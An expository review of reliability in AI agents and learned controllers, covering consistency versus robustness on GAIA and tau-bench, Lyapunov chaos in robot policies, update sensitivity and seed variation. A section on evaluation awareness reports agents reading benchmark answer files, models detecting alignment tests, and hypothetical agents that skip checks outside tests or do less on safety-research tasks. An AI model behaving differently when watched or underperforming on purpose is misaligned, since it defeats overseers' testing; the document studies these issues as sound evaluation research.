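Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, is tied for the highest outcome consistency of all 15 agents on GAIA but has the lowest robustness to rewording. It is consistent mostly because it consistently fails. Its accuracy is 12.9%, and an agent with that accuracy cannot score below about 0.55 for consistency, the score it would get if its success rate were 12.9% on every task. For GPT-5.5, with an accuracy of 62.8%, the minimum is about 0.07. Very weak and nearly perfect agents therefore start with an advantage on this measure.

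Task difficulty has a similar effect. Consistency usually rose or fell steadily from GAIA's easy tasks to its hard ones, depending on the model, although Rabanser and colleagues had expected outcomes to vary most on tasks of medium difficulty. They think some models were more consistent on hard tasks because those models failed them every time.

Rabanser and colleagues found that robustness, safety and calibration (how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate) generally improve with model size. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 have calibration scores of 0.36 and 0.89, averaged over both benchmarks, and avoid rule violations on 67% and 96% of tasks, respectively. Smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because a larger model can solve a task in more ways and so varies more in which one it uses. But the four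 most accurate agents also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, between 0.81 and 0.87.

The agents handled technical problems much better than reworded instructions. With results averaged over the two benchmarks, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed and nine did when data formats changed, but only two did when the instructions were reworded to sound like a hurried user's. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, because a server error seems more serious than a typo.

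The fault test may have been easy. Its program triggers a fault in 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode it then retries the call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. A fault therefore reaches the agent in only $0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 2.1\%$ of calls. An agent that makes 20 calls in a task has about a 65% chance of encountering no faults.

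Rewording did more damage on GAIA than on τ-bench. In an airline's booking system only a few sequences of actions make sense, so an agent that slightly misreads a request may still end up doing the right thing. On the open web, the same misreading can start a different search, and each later step builds on it. The gap matters for anyone who infers robustness from a tidy test environment, as Claude 3 Haiku's scores of 1.00 and 0.66 show rather starkly. (With 20.5% accuracy on 26 tasks, the 1.00 also rests on only about five tasks' worth of success.)

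### Do the two properties go together?

Four agents tie for the highest outcome consistency on GAIA, at 0.84, and their scores for robustness to rewording are 0.66, 0.77, 0.88 and 0.96. The two agents with the lowest outcome consistency, at 0.58, score 0.73 and 1.00 on robustness. Outcome consistency was therefore almost no help in predicting these agents' robustness to rewording.

Across all 15 agents and both benchmarks, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.14, but this is weak evidence about agents in general. With so few agents, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.4, and leaving out the least consistent agent changes the correlation to about +0.17. The agents also aren't independent, because they come from three companies and several are successive versions of one product. The data are evidence against a strong positive correlation but are consistent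 with a modest one in either direction.

Some of the noise comes from the inconsistency itself. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on each of 26 tasks, regardless of wording, and tries each task five times as originally worded and once in each of five rewordings. Luck alone would typically move the ratio of its two accuracies by about 0.12. Because the formula caps the ratio at 1, this agent's robustness would average about 0.95 even though the wording made no difference. Luck would not lower the score of a perfectly consistent agent. The scoring therefore slightly raises the correlation between consistency and robustness, which was still close to zero.

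This also gives some support to the idea that reproducibility is a soft precondition for demonstrating stability. Inconsistent outcomes make robustness harder to measure, but more runs can remedy this.

Consistency and robustness could also be linked within a single agent. If an agent solves a task on three runs out of five, small chance differences between runs are evidently enough to change the result, and rewording the task might well change it too. One test would be whether the tasks with split results are the ones whose outcomes change most often after rewording. That would require results for each task rather than scores averaged over whole benchmarks.

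The scores also don't show how consistency or robustness holds up under a large shift. Rabanser and colleagues left out deliberate attacks, and they say that their format changes don't cover changes such as a database moving to a new structure. The rewordings keep the meaning of the task, and language models have presumably seen a lot of hurried typing in training. Some rewordings may even help. In one published example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and the rewording asks for the population of Paris, which gives the agent the answer to the first part. The only filtering Rabanser and colleagues describe removed formatting debris and versions shorter than ten characters, whereas Faghih and colleagues had other models check that the meaning was preserved. Because these changes are so mild, an agent that loses a third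 of its accuracy under them is fragile even to small shifts, but an agent that loses none could still fail under a larger one.

### Whether consistency is worth wanting

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that consistency is not always desirable by agreeing that it depends on the use. A program that writes code inside an automated build should give the same output for the same input, but a brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time fails at its purpose. They also concede that an agent that follows a fixed sequence of actions is easier to audit but may adapt less well to an obstacle, and that rewarding consistency in training could suppress the exploration that helps a model generalise. They reply that developers can change the weight of each measure or leave it out.

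That reply works for someone choosing a tool for one job. It works less well for the overall reliability score, which by default weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally. An agent with a consistency of 1 and a robustness of 0.5 gets the same total as one with those two scores reversed, though the people relying on them face very different risks.

They also consider the objection that reliability adds nothing to accuracy, since an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent. They accept this for perfect accuracy and reply that no current agent is close to it on realistic tasks. They argue that below perfect accuracy, two agents with the same accuracy can fail very differently. A developer whose agent fails on the same 40% of tasks each time can find those tasks, fix some and send the rest to a person, which isn't possible when the agent fails on a different 40%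 each time.

This is probably the best practical case for consistency, but it holds only if the list of failing tasks stays the same in use. The agent that solves 50 tasks as originally worded solves only 25 after rewording. A developer who tested only the original wording would have a reproducible list of 50 safe tasks, but the agent would fail half of them for a customer who used the new wording. So the benefit of consistent failure depends on robustness, which the consistency score doesn't measure. Rabanser and colleagues do not present their scores as sufficient, and they warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user did not intend.

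### When the agent can tell it is a test

While preparing their final results, Rabanser and colleagues discovered that they were revealing the benchmark's name to the agents. Many GAIA tasks come with a file, and the full file path given to the agent included the name. Princeton University describes two further leaks: the agents could open a file that held the correct answers, and some went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. Rabanser and colleagues fixed all three leaks.

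The benchmark's name in a file path is a sign that the agent is being tested. Every test input contains such a sign, and inputs in ordinary use almost never do. Because the sign is part of the input, this difference is a distribution shift even if the tasks are otherwise the same.

Suppose an airline agent verifies the customer's identity when $c=1$ and skips the check when $c=0$. Five runs of each test task give the same result, so its consistency is 1. Rewording the customer's request doesn't change the file path, so its robustness is also 1. In use, where $c=0$, it never checks anyone's identity. Like policy B in the two-feature example, the agent relies on a feature that training never separated from the right one. More runs and paraphrases would not reveal the problem, because none of them changes $c$.

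A tester can expose it by changing the cue while keeping the task the same. The same method works for other context, such as the stated purpose of a task. Suppose a tester presents a set of coding tasks first as research on making models more capable and then as safety research, and an agent completes 60% of them under the first framing and 30% under the second (invented figures). Its robustness to the change is 0.5, with the first framing as the baseline. Repeating the safety version alone would not reveal the gap, since a score of 30% could mean that the tasks were hard.

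The two framings are not paraphrases, because a task's purpose is part of its meaning and may be a good reason to act differently. Equal effort under both may therefore be the wrong target for stability. A better target would be for the agent to either do the work properly or say openly that it won't.

Real models sometimes detect that they are being tested. According to Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment*, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, which OpenAI defines as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information, fell about 30-fold. But the models often detected that their alignment was being tested, so it was hard to tell how much of the fall would carry over to ordinary use.

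A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently as a result. Whether test results carry over to ordinary use also depends on how often the model has the same suspicion there. Suppose the suspicion arises in 90% of tests. If it also arose in 90% of real tasks, it would hardly distinguish tests from use, and the results might carry over quite well. If it arose in 5% of real tasks, nearly all the test evidence would come from a condition that is rare in real use.

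Real use can also reveal failures that tests miss for more ordinary reasons. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes giving some of the company's staff a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. They saw kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, so a short test could be perfectly repeatable and still end before any of those actions occurred.

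Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose attaching conditions like these to any claim that an agent is reliable. A bank would state how independently the agent acts, in what operational design domain, with which permitted actions and under which controls. The claim lapses if the agent operates outside any of these limits, and a new model version or an added tool can void or narrow it. Any assurance above the lowest level requires testing the agent in the environment where it will work. That should remove many accidental cues that it is being tested, such as a benchmark's name in a file path. Testers will still have to stage the rare and dangerous situations, though, and an unguarded password may look like a test even in the real environment.

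## Deterministic robot controllers whose paths diverge from nearly identical starts

A robot controller works in a loop, as a language-model agent does. It reads its sensors, moves the robot, and then reads sensors that its own movement has changed. If $s_t$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings at step $t$, $\pi$ is a frozen deterministic policy and $f$ is the physics, then

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t)).$$

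If $\pi$ and $f$ have no randomness, a robot that starts twice from exactly the same state follows the same path both times. Outside a simulator, nobody can set the state exactly, so it matters how far apart two paths end up when their starts differ slightly.

### How fast a small gap grows

The maximal Lyapunov exponent, $\lambda$, is the average rate at which nearby paths separate. If $\delta_t$ is the gap between them at step $t$,

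$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\;\lim_{\delta_0\to 0}\;\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_0}.$$

While the gap between the two paths is small, it is roughly $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$. If the initial gap $\delta_0$ is one millionth and $\lambda$ is 0.1 per step, the gap reaches size 1 when $e^{0.1t} = 10^6$, which gives $t = \ln(10^6)/0.1 \approx 138$ steps. A sensor a thousand times more precise would cut the initial gap to one billionth, but the gap would still reach size 1 at about step 207.

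The Lyapunov time, $1/\lambda$, is ten steps here. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes it as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state are effectively meaningless, but with so small an initial gap, predictions would stay useful for more than ten Lyapunov times.

The paths converge if $\lambda$ is negative and separate if it is positive. Joint limits often bound the separation, so the paths end up moving through the same region with no visible relation to each other, which is called chaos. A chaotic controller can still have perfect output reproducibility, because a gap of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the value of $\lambda$.

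Keeping the gap at exactly zero takes some care even in simulation. MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research, guarantees exact reproducibility only within a single version. According to the documentation of Gymnasium, a library of test tasks, results differ between versions because the versions order floating-point operations differently. The same rounding effect changed language models' replies. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a difference of $10^{-16}$ would grow to size 1 in about 370 steps.

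### Chaotic walkers

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for trained policies. They used seven simulated tasks: moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, making a two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and making a cheetah-like robot run. For each task, they trained three policies with each of three algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3). To estimate an exponent, they nudged the state by 0.0001 and tracked the gap between the original and nudged paths for 1,000 steps, rescaling it every ten steps to keep it small.

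On the three simple tasks, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents. Those tasks reward holding the system in one place, so the policies learned to return to it. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic even on these tasks, and all three algorithms produced chaotic motion on the four harder ones. In one demonstration, a SAC policy controlled walkers whose starting torso angles differed by at most a thousandth of a degree. Their paths had clearly diverged after about 50 steps, and their total rewards varied considerably.

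Young and Pugeault then changed how Dreamer V3 trains. Dreamer V3 learns a model of its environment and improves its policy on futures that the model generates. Because the model is partly random, one starting state leads to several possible futures. Young and Pugeault generated three at a time and penalised the policy for the variance between them. The last column below extrapolates from their exponents, assuming that the gap grows at a constant rate.

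| Task | Reward (maximum 1,000), without → with penalty | Exponent, without → with penalty | Steps for a gap of 0.0001 to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 869.5 → 880.5 | 0.0326 → −0.0275 | 283 → never |
| Pole balancing | 978.6 → 970.5 | 0.0249 → 0.0231 | 370 → 399 |
| Pole swing-up | 781.4 → 866.4 | 0.0149 → 0.0235 | 618 → 392 |
| Walker, standing | 973.0 → 961.6 | 0.1688 → 0.0654 | 55 → 141 |
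| Walker, walking | 948.6 → 950.7 | 0.1614 → 0.1405 | 57 → 66 |
| Walker, running | 646.3 → 698.4 | 0.1345 → 0.1106 | 68 → 83 |
| Cheetah, running | 737.7 → 675.2 | 0.0337 → 0.0283 | 273 → 325 |

The penalty made paths converge only for the point mass. The walkers' paths still diverged early in a 1,000-step episode (one run of the task), and the exponent for swinging up the pole rose.

In their closest test to a distribution shift, they added random noise to every observation after training without any. The penalised policies earned clearly more reward than plain Dreamer V3 on four of the six tasks and about the same on the other two. But changes in the exponent poorly predicted which tasks would benefit. The standing walker had by far the largest fall in its exponent among the six, yet it gained no reward under noise. The pole swing-up task gained reward although its exponent had risen.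 The standing walker's movements did become steadier under noise, so whether the penalty improved stability again depends on whether stability refers to the path or the reward.

### Is it the task or the policy?

One objection is that walking itself is sensitive to small changes. If a foot lands a moment earlier, the forces on the whole body change. According to MuJoCo's manual, contact events have high Lyapunov exponents in any rigid-body simulator and in real-world physics. If so, it seems wrong to attribute the divergence to the policy.

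Young and Pugeault gave a partial answer in 2024 by also running each task with a controller that did nothing, and its exponent was zero every time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a walker that takes no action presumably collapses and stays down, so small differences in its starting state don't grow.

Their follow-up is a better test. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, start from a finished policy and keep the physics the same. They run the policy from 128 starting states, select the run with the highest reward, and use its sequence of observations as a reference path. Then they continue training with a different reward. At each step they find the point on the reference path closest to the robot's current observation and take the next point on the path as the target. If the robot's next observation is at distance $d$ from that target, the reward is

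$$\frac{1}{\tfrac{17}{3}d^2 + 1},$$

which is 1 on target and 0.15 at a distance of one. The policy therefore learns to return to the path after a disturbance.

For a SAC policy that makes a humanoid walk, this cut the exponent from 0.1918 to 0.0034, while reward on the original task rose slightly, from 919.6 to 939.7. A gap of 0.0001 would then take about 2,700 steps to reach size 1, which is longer than the episode, compared with 48 steps at the old rate. The robot, physics and task were the same in both cases, so the task alone cannot explain the chaos.

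The lowest possible exponent for a walking robot is probably close to zero, because if the robot starts a millimetre further along the track, nothing removes that difference.

A narrower form of the objection still holds. The original reward for the walking humanoid depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so nothing in training discourages its limbs from moving differently each time. Young and Pugeault attribute the chaos partly to rewards that leave such movements unconstrained. Contact with the ground makes nearby paths diverge, and the reward influences whether the policy learns to bring them back together.

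The method also worked much less well for the PPO algorithm. The paper reports a roughly tenfold reduction in the exponents for both algorithms, but its figures show one only for SAC, where the exponents fell by factors of 8 to 56. With PPO, the largest reduction was about threefold, and the walker's exponent rose slightly on the walking task. A low exponent can mean that a robot recovers well from disturbances or that it has already fallen over. The PPO humanoids had exponents of around 0.01 from the start because they had hardly learned the task, earning fewer than 84 of 1,000 possible points.

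### When feedback damps errors

A system whose state is a single number illustrates what determines whether disturbances shrink or grow. Without a policy, the system multiplies its state by 0.9 at every step, so disturbances gradually shrink. A policy that observes the state and adds −0.9 times its value changes the factor to 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, which removes any disturbance in one step.

If the physics change so that the system multiplies its state by −0.9 instead, it still settles without control. But with the same policy, the factor is −0.9 − 0.9 = −1.8, and a gap of one millionth exceeds 1 within 24 steps. The policy is as deterministic as before. Its action also changes by less than the state does, so checking the local stability of the policy alone would not reveal a problem. The amplification comes from combining this policy with the new physics, and an exponent measured under the old physics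 would not have revealed it.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that paths can diverge in this way under policies that imitate an expert. They construct two systems, each stable on its own and under its own expert but unstable under the other's expert. The experts' demonstrations look the same in both, so training on them can't distinguish the two systems. For any smooth, deterministic policy learned from these demonstrations, the construction includes a system where the policy's error grows by a factor of about 1.05 per step, or about 130 over 100 steps, until it reaches a ceiling. In their simulations, the policy's error when controlling the system rose during training even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell.

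They also give conditions under which feedback damps errors. Suppose that the gap between two paths shrinks to at most $C\rho^t$ times its initial size after $t$ steps, with $\rho$ below 1, and that the effects of past differences in action fade at the same rate. If this holds for the learned policy together with the real system, the extra cost in use is at most

$$\frac{C}{1-\rho}(2+L)$$

times the error on the expert's data, however long the task lasts. Here $L$ limits how sharply the action can change with the state. For $C = 1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $L = 1$, the multiple is 30. A learner that doesn't know the physics can't check this condition directly, but Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary imitation also avoids the explosion if the expert stabilises the system and the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states.

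Less feedback is sometimes better. In the systems studied, which are stable when left alone, policies that chose several actions at a time without using the state in between avoided the exponential growth.

In a turbulent flow, by contrast, feedback was essential. *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake* (2025) describes a learned controller that reduced the drag on a blunt body. Without control, the wake behind the body switches between two patterns. The controller settled it into one. When the researchers replayed the same sequence of actions without feedback from a different starting condition, the switching continued and performance fell markedly. The controller had kept the result steady by taking different actions when the flow differed, which a fixed sequence could not do.

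### One update away from a fall

Changing a policy's weights slightly can have much the same effect as changing its starting state slightly, because it alters every action a little and the control loop accumulates the differences. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured this for 600 policies, 200 from each of TD3, SAC and PPO. They applied a single training update to each policy using a random batch of data, ran the updated policy once from a fixed starting state, and recorded its return, the total reward over the episode. They did this 1,000 times per policy, each time updating the original policy with a new batch. The policies and simulator were deterministic, so any spread in a policy's returns came from the updates.

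The spread was wide for many policies, and Rahn and colleagues call the region around such a policy a noisy neighborhood. They measure the risk of failure as the share of updates after which the return falls below half of its most common value. This share reached about 10% for some policies, while others with a similar average return had almost no such failures.

Rahn and colleagues compared successful and failing policies from the same neighborhood and found that the failures were sudden. The two policies usually collected reward at almost the same rate until one made a misstep. A walker then fell, which ended the episode, while a cheetah-like robot got stuck and only sometimes recovered. One fragile policy had a curved gait that was sometimes faster than a sturdier policy's upright gait.

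If a developer tests a policy with a 10% failure share and then runs one more update before release, the released policy has a one-in-ten chance of earning less than half the usual return. Repeating the original test before the update would not reveal this risk.

Developers can avoid such regions. Rahn and colleagues continued training with TD3 but rejected any update that worsened the average of the lowest returns in the new neighborhood. Within 40 steps, this reduced the failure share more than ordinary training did. Copying a policy is less dependable. New policies trained to imitate TD3 policies matched their average returns well, but for one walker the correlation between the failure shares of original and copy was only 0.22.

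*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) connects these neighborhoods to disturbed actions. Adapting a 2025 proof by Lee and Yoon, it shows that, under smoothness assumptions, a policy that loses little reward when its weights change slightly also loses little when its actions change slightly. The result doesn't cover other kinds of shift.

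### Reproducibility as a narrow spread of returns

In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) assess "policy reproducibility" by running one trained policy many times in a noisy environment and measuring how widely its returns spread. This is different from output reproducibility. The noise can affect the starting state, the physics, the sensors, the actions, the reward or the policy's weights.

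In a noise-free simulator, a policy always earns the same return from a given start, so a chaotic walker and a steady one both have a spread of zero. If the starts vary, the chaotic walker's paths separate, and its returns spread out whenever some of those paths earn less. The measure therefore detects sensitivity that bitwise repetition cannot, as long as that sensitivity affects the return. Flageat and colleagues also propose a version that compares behaviour, such as how long each foot touches the ground, which can detect differences between paths that earn the same return.

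They ran each policy 256 times. On a four-legged robot with noisy actions, SAC policies had an average return of about 6,750 and a spread of 119. Evolution strategies, a method that tries many random variations of a policy's weights and moves towards those that do better, reached only about 4,350, but with a spread of 0.87. Flageat and colleagues suspect that this method yields steadier policies because it optimises the average over a neighborhood of weights. (On a second robot, its advantage largely disappeared.)

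To choose between policies, they score each one by its average return minus $\alpha$ times the spread, where the user sets $\alpha$. With these figures, SAC scores higher until $\alpha$ exceeds about 20, so a user has to dislike spread quite strongly to prefer the steadier policy.

Their measure of spread can entirely miss failures that happen less than half the time. It is the median distance of the returns from their median, which they chose because outliers hardly affect it. But their motivating example is a robot that cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of days and burns the eggs on the other 15%. If every superb breakfast scores 1 and every burnt one 0, the median is 1 and most days are at distance zero from it, so the spread is zero and the robot counts as perfectly reproducible. The standard deviation, which they report as an alternative, would be 0.36, and the failure share of Rahn and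 colleagues would be 15%.

Flageat and colleagues tested with the same noise they used in training. They point out that the measure could also be applied under a shift, such as the move from simulation to a real robot, but a narrow spread under the training noise doesn't show how wide the spread will be under such a shift.

### Following performance over time

A shift can also develop gradually, and an average score may then hide its effect. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with three invented agents that all average 10 points while conditions worsen. One holds steady, one declines slowly, and one starts highest and finishes lowest. The researchers propose recording performance episode by episode. For cases where testers can't control when the shift occurs, they recommend fitting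 a trend, forecasting the next 100 episodes with 99% prediction intervals, and calling one agent better only if the intervals don't overlap.

If testers control the shift, reproducibility lets them measure its effect exactly. They run an agent twice with the same seed in a deterministic simulator and introduce the shift halfway through one of the runs. The runs are identical up to that point, so any later difference between them is the effect of the shift.

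Fujimoto and colleagues tried both methods on Atari games, using image changes designed to mislead the agent. Agents trained with the A2C algorithm generally held up better than PPO agents when the attacks were constant from the halfway point. When the attacks came at random times, PPO agents tended to do better in most games, though the intervals usually overlapped. The ranking depended on the timing of the shift as well as its kind. In a simulated power grid run by five cooperating agents, replacing one or two with competent agents from another team did little harm. Replacing three caused a steep drop, and replacing one with an untrained agent caused an even steeper one.

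A matched pair of runs is harder to interpret when the controller is chaotic. Once the shift has altered the path at all, the runs separate at the rate $\lambda$, and the walker may fall in one run but, by luck, not in the other. Even a tiny shift, such as turning the walker's torso by a thousandth of a degree, could produce a large difference in reward between a single pair of runs. Testers therefore need to average over many starting states before they can attribute a drop in reward to the shift.

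## Atari agents that differ only in their random seed

*Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Avery, Kenney and colleagues, 2022) compares the actions chosen in the same situation by agents trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. It makes this comparison in three Atari games, first in situations from ordinary play and again after edits to the game, so the results show how agreement between seeds changes under a small shift.

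They consider what happens when a developer retrains an agent. Each new version is one of many policies the same training recipe could have produced, and other software may depend on how the old version behaved. Their example is a program that operates a car's turn signals and relies on a learned driving policy. Explanations of a policy's behavior can also go out of date. If one version stops at a junction because of a stop sign but a retrained version drives on, the explanation applies only to the first version.

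Avery and colleagues used eight learning algorithms to train agents on Space Invaders, Breakout and Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, with eleven agents for each algorithm and game. They had one of the eleven play the game and picked 30 moments at random from its play. They edited each moment in 88 ways for Space Invaders, 70 for Amidar and 39 for Breakout. Some edits removed an enemy, moved the player's starting position or changed the width of the paddle. One turned the shield icons in Space Invaders upside down, which changes how the shields look but not the protection they give. They kept the edits small enough that a person could easily carry on playing. They then compared the actions of the other ten agents in every original and edited state.

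### How the score works

Their score, which they call interventional robustness, is

$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{JSD}}{\log_2 N},$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far several probability distributions differ. If agent $i$ assigns the probabilities $P_i$ to its possible actions and $\bar{P}$ is the average of these distributions over the agents, then

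$$\text{JSD} = H(\bar{P}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(P_i), \qquad H(P) = -\sum_a P(a)\log_2 P(a).$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is zero when one action has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. $R$ is 1 when all the agents choose the same action and 0 when each chooses a different one.

Suppose ten deterministic agents split evenly between two actions. Each agent's own entropy is zero, so JSD is the entropy of a fifty-fifty mixture, which is 1. Since $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$, the score is $1 - 1/3.32 \approx 0.70$. The score can therefore look like fairly strong agreement when only 20 of the 45 pairs of agents, or 44%, choose the same action. A nine-to-one split scores 0.86.

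Agents that pressed buttons at random would also score above zero, because with so few actions available some agents would choose the same one. Amidar has ten actions, Space Invaders six and Breakout four. Ten agents choosing uniformly at random would average about 0.23, 0.35 and 0.47 respectively, so a score of 0.5 is much closer to chance in Breakout than in Amidar.

(For policies that draw their actions at random, the published procedure draws one action from each agent, scores the draws, and averages over repeated trials. Ten agents with identical probabilities can therefore score well below 1. This probably lowers the figures for A2C and PPO, which learn random policies.)

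### Agents that agree and play badly

The table gives average scores after 10 million frames of training, first for the original states and then for the edited ones.

| Algorithm | Amidar | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.33 → 0.58 | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.47 → 0.36 |
| DDQN | 0.35 → 0.60 | 0.57 → 0.62 | 0.49 → 0.42 |
| C51 | 0.26 → 0.31 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.47 |
| Rainbow | 0.32 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.50 | 0.51 → 0.64 |
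| A2C | 0.34 → 0.41 | 0.73 → 0.67 | 0.44 → 0.38 |
| PPO | 0.29 → 0.27 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.42 → 0.32 |
| VSARSA | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.71 → 0.78 |
| VQN | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.63 → 0.68 | 0.81 → 0.94 |
| Random choice | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

VSARSA and VQN agents had the highest agreement overall, and they consistently played poorly. In Amidar, agents from either algorithm almost always chose the same action, regardless of seed or edit.

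Agents with hardly any training agreed just as well. After 50,000 frames, DQN, DDQN and C51 had agreement scores of at least 0.99 in all three games, on both original and edited states. Avery and colleagues found that these agents were repeating a default action. As the agents learned to play, they began choosing different actions and agreement fell. Avery and colleagues describe a slow recovery later in training, as agents converge on similar strategies, but the averages for edited states only partly support this. Between 3 and 10 million frames in Space Invaders, C51 rose from 0.34 to 0.47, while DQN barely changed and DDQN fell from 0.50 to 0.42.

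More often than not, the agents that played best agreed with each other less than the middling ones did, and Avery and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor predictor of agreement. But Rainbow's agents played Space Invaders well and also had an agreement score of 0.64 on edited states. Some trained agents hardly agreed at all. In Breakout, for instance, Rainbow's agreement scores were only a few hundredths above random choice.

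Low agreement is not clearly a fault. Two agents may have learned different strategies that work equally well, and many single actions in a video game don't matter much. While the ball in Breakout is travelling away from the paddle, one agent can drift left and another right without affecting the result. The agreement score weights such moments the same as the instant before the ball is lost. Avery and colleagues accept that agents could carry out one strategy through different actions, but they consider it implausible and leave the question to later work. Because their score compares actions rather than the points agents earn after an edit, it can't show whether the disagreements did any harm.

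### Familiar and unfamiliar states

A natural guess is that agents trained with different seeds act alike in states they have practiced often and differently elsewhere. Avery and colleagues cite *Measuring and characterizing generalization in deep reinforcement learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2021) for the claim that changing the initial weights or data order can produce policies that act identically in familiar states and radically differently in unfamiliar ones.

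The Atari scores fit this only loosely. Edits lowered agreement in 11 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and game and raised it in the other 13, in some cases by tiny amounts. Most trained agents also disagreed a good deal before any edit. One reason may be that the original states were unfamiliar to some agents. These states came from the eleventh agent's play, and the other ten might have reached quite different states on their own.

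The rise in Amidar is especially odd, because DQN agents agreed much more after an edit (0.58) than before it (0.33). An earlier version of the cited work, *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), suggests an unflattering explanation. Witty, Lee and colleagues trained a more advanced form of DQN on Amidar, where the player earns points by covering the line segments of a grid while avoiding enemies. The game is deterministic and always starts from the same position, so an agent that always picks its highest-rated action plays the same game every time. When they filled in a single segment before the start, the agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude, even though the change left it slightly closer to finishing the level.

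Filling in a few segments and moving the player's starting position harmed the agent's play most. In these games the agent mostly stood still, and it often lost without covering any segments. If the DQN agents of Avery and colleagues also stood still on unfamiliar boards, they would agree more after an edit because they all failed in the same way. This is a guess, since neither team tested it.

The edited games were still playable, since agents that Witty and colleagues trained on boards with filled segments earned 77% of the reward that the original agent earned in the original game, and agents trained with random starting positions earned 90%. More training on the standard game made the original agent slightly worse at coping with edits, but starting every training game with 50 random actions almost doubled the reward on all the edited boards. So an agent could repeat its training game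 perfectly and still fail after a change that a person would hardly notice.

### When training leaves the choice open

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain in general terms why training runs that differ only in their seed can produce different predictors. A training recipe is underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. Which one the developer gets then depends on something arbitrary, such as the seed. The two-feature policies A and B are a small example, because training fixed the sum of each policy's two weights but the difference between those weights depended on the seed.

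D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a failure in which the training data favour the wrong rule. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. Because the ink carries real information about the diagnosis, the most accurate classifier on such data uses it, and we would expect classifiers trained from different seeds to share the fault. Comparing seeds can therefore reveal underspecification but would probably miss this other failure.

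They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed between copies. They tested each copy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, severely corrupted versions of them, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
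| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The spread between seeds was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. The ImageNet test set has 50,000 photographs, so errors scattered at random would produce a spread of only about 0.2 points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was also little help in choosing a good copy, because it correlated only weakly with accuracy on each kind of corrupted image, and none of these correlations was statistically distinguishable from zero.

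However, the seed explains only a small part of the failure. Pixelation lowered the average network's accuracy by 56 points, and even an exceptionally good seed would have recovered only a few of them. The spread across seeds also depends heavily on the shift, since on ObjectNet it was barely larger than on ordinary photographs.

But networks with similar accuracy can still disagree about individual images. D'Amour and colleagues compared pairs of ResNet-50 copies on the object types that ImageNet and ObjectNet share. The two copies gave different answers for 24.5% of the ImageNet photographs and 50.9% of the ObjectNet ones, even though their accuracies on ObjectNet were nearly equal. Anyone who retrained such a network and checked only its overall accuracy would miss these differences.

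### What fixing the seed achieves

A developer can remove this variation by fixing the seed. Avery and colleagues assume training reproducibility, meaning that a recipe with every incidental choice fixed returns exactly the same policy each time. But the recipe is still just as underspecified. The developer has committed to one of the policies it could return without learning how well that policy performs outside the training distribution.

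If the accuracies of the 50 networks on pixelated images follow a bell curve, the best and worst would typically be about 25% and 14%. A developer who fixed either seed could retrain the network a hundred times, getting the same weights and passing the standard test every time. Telling the two networks apart would require testing them on pixelated images with known labels.

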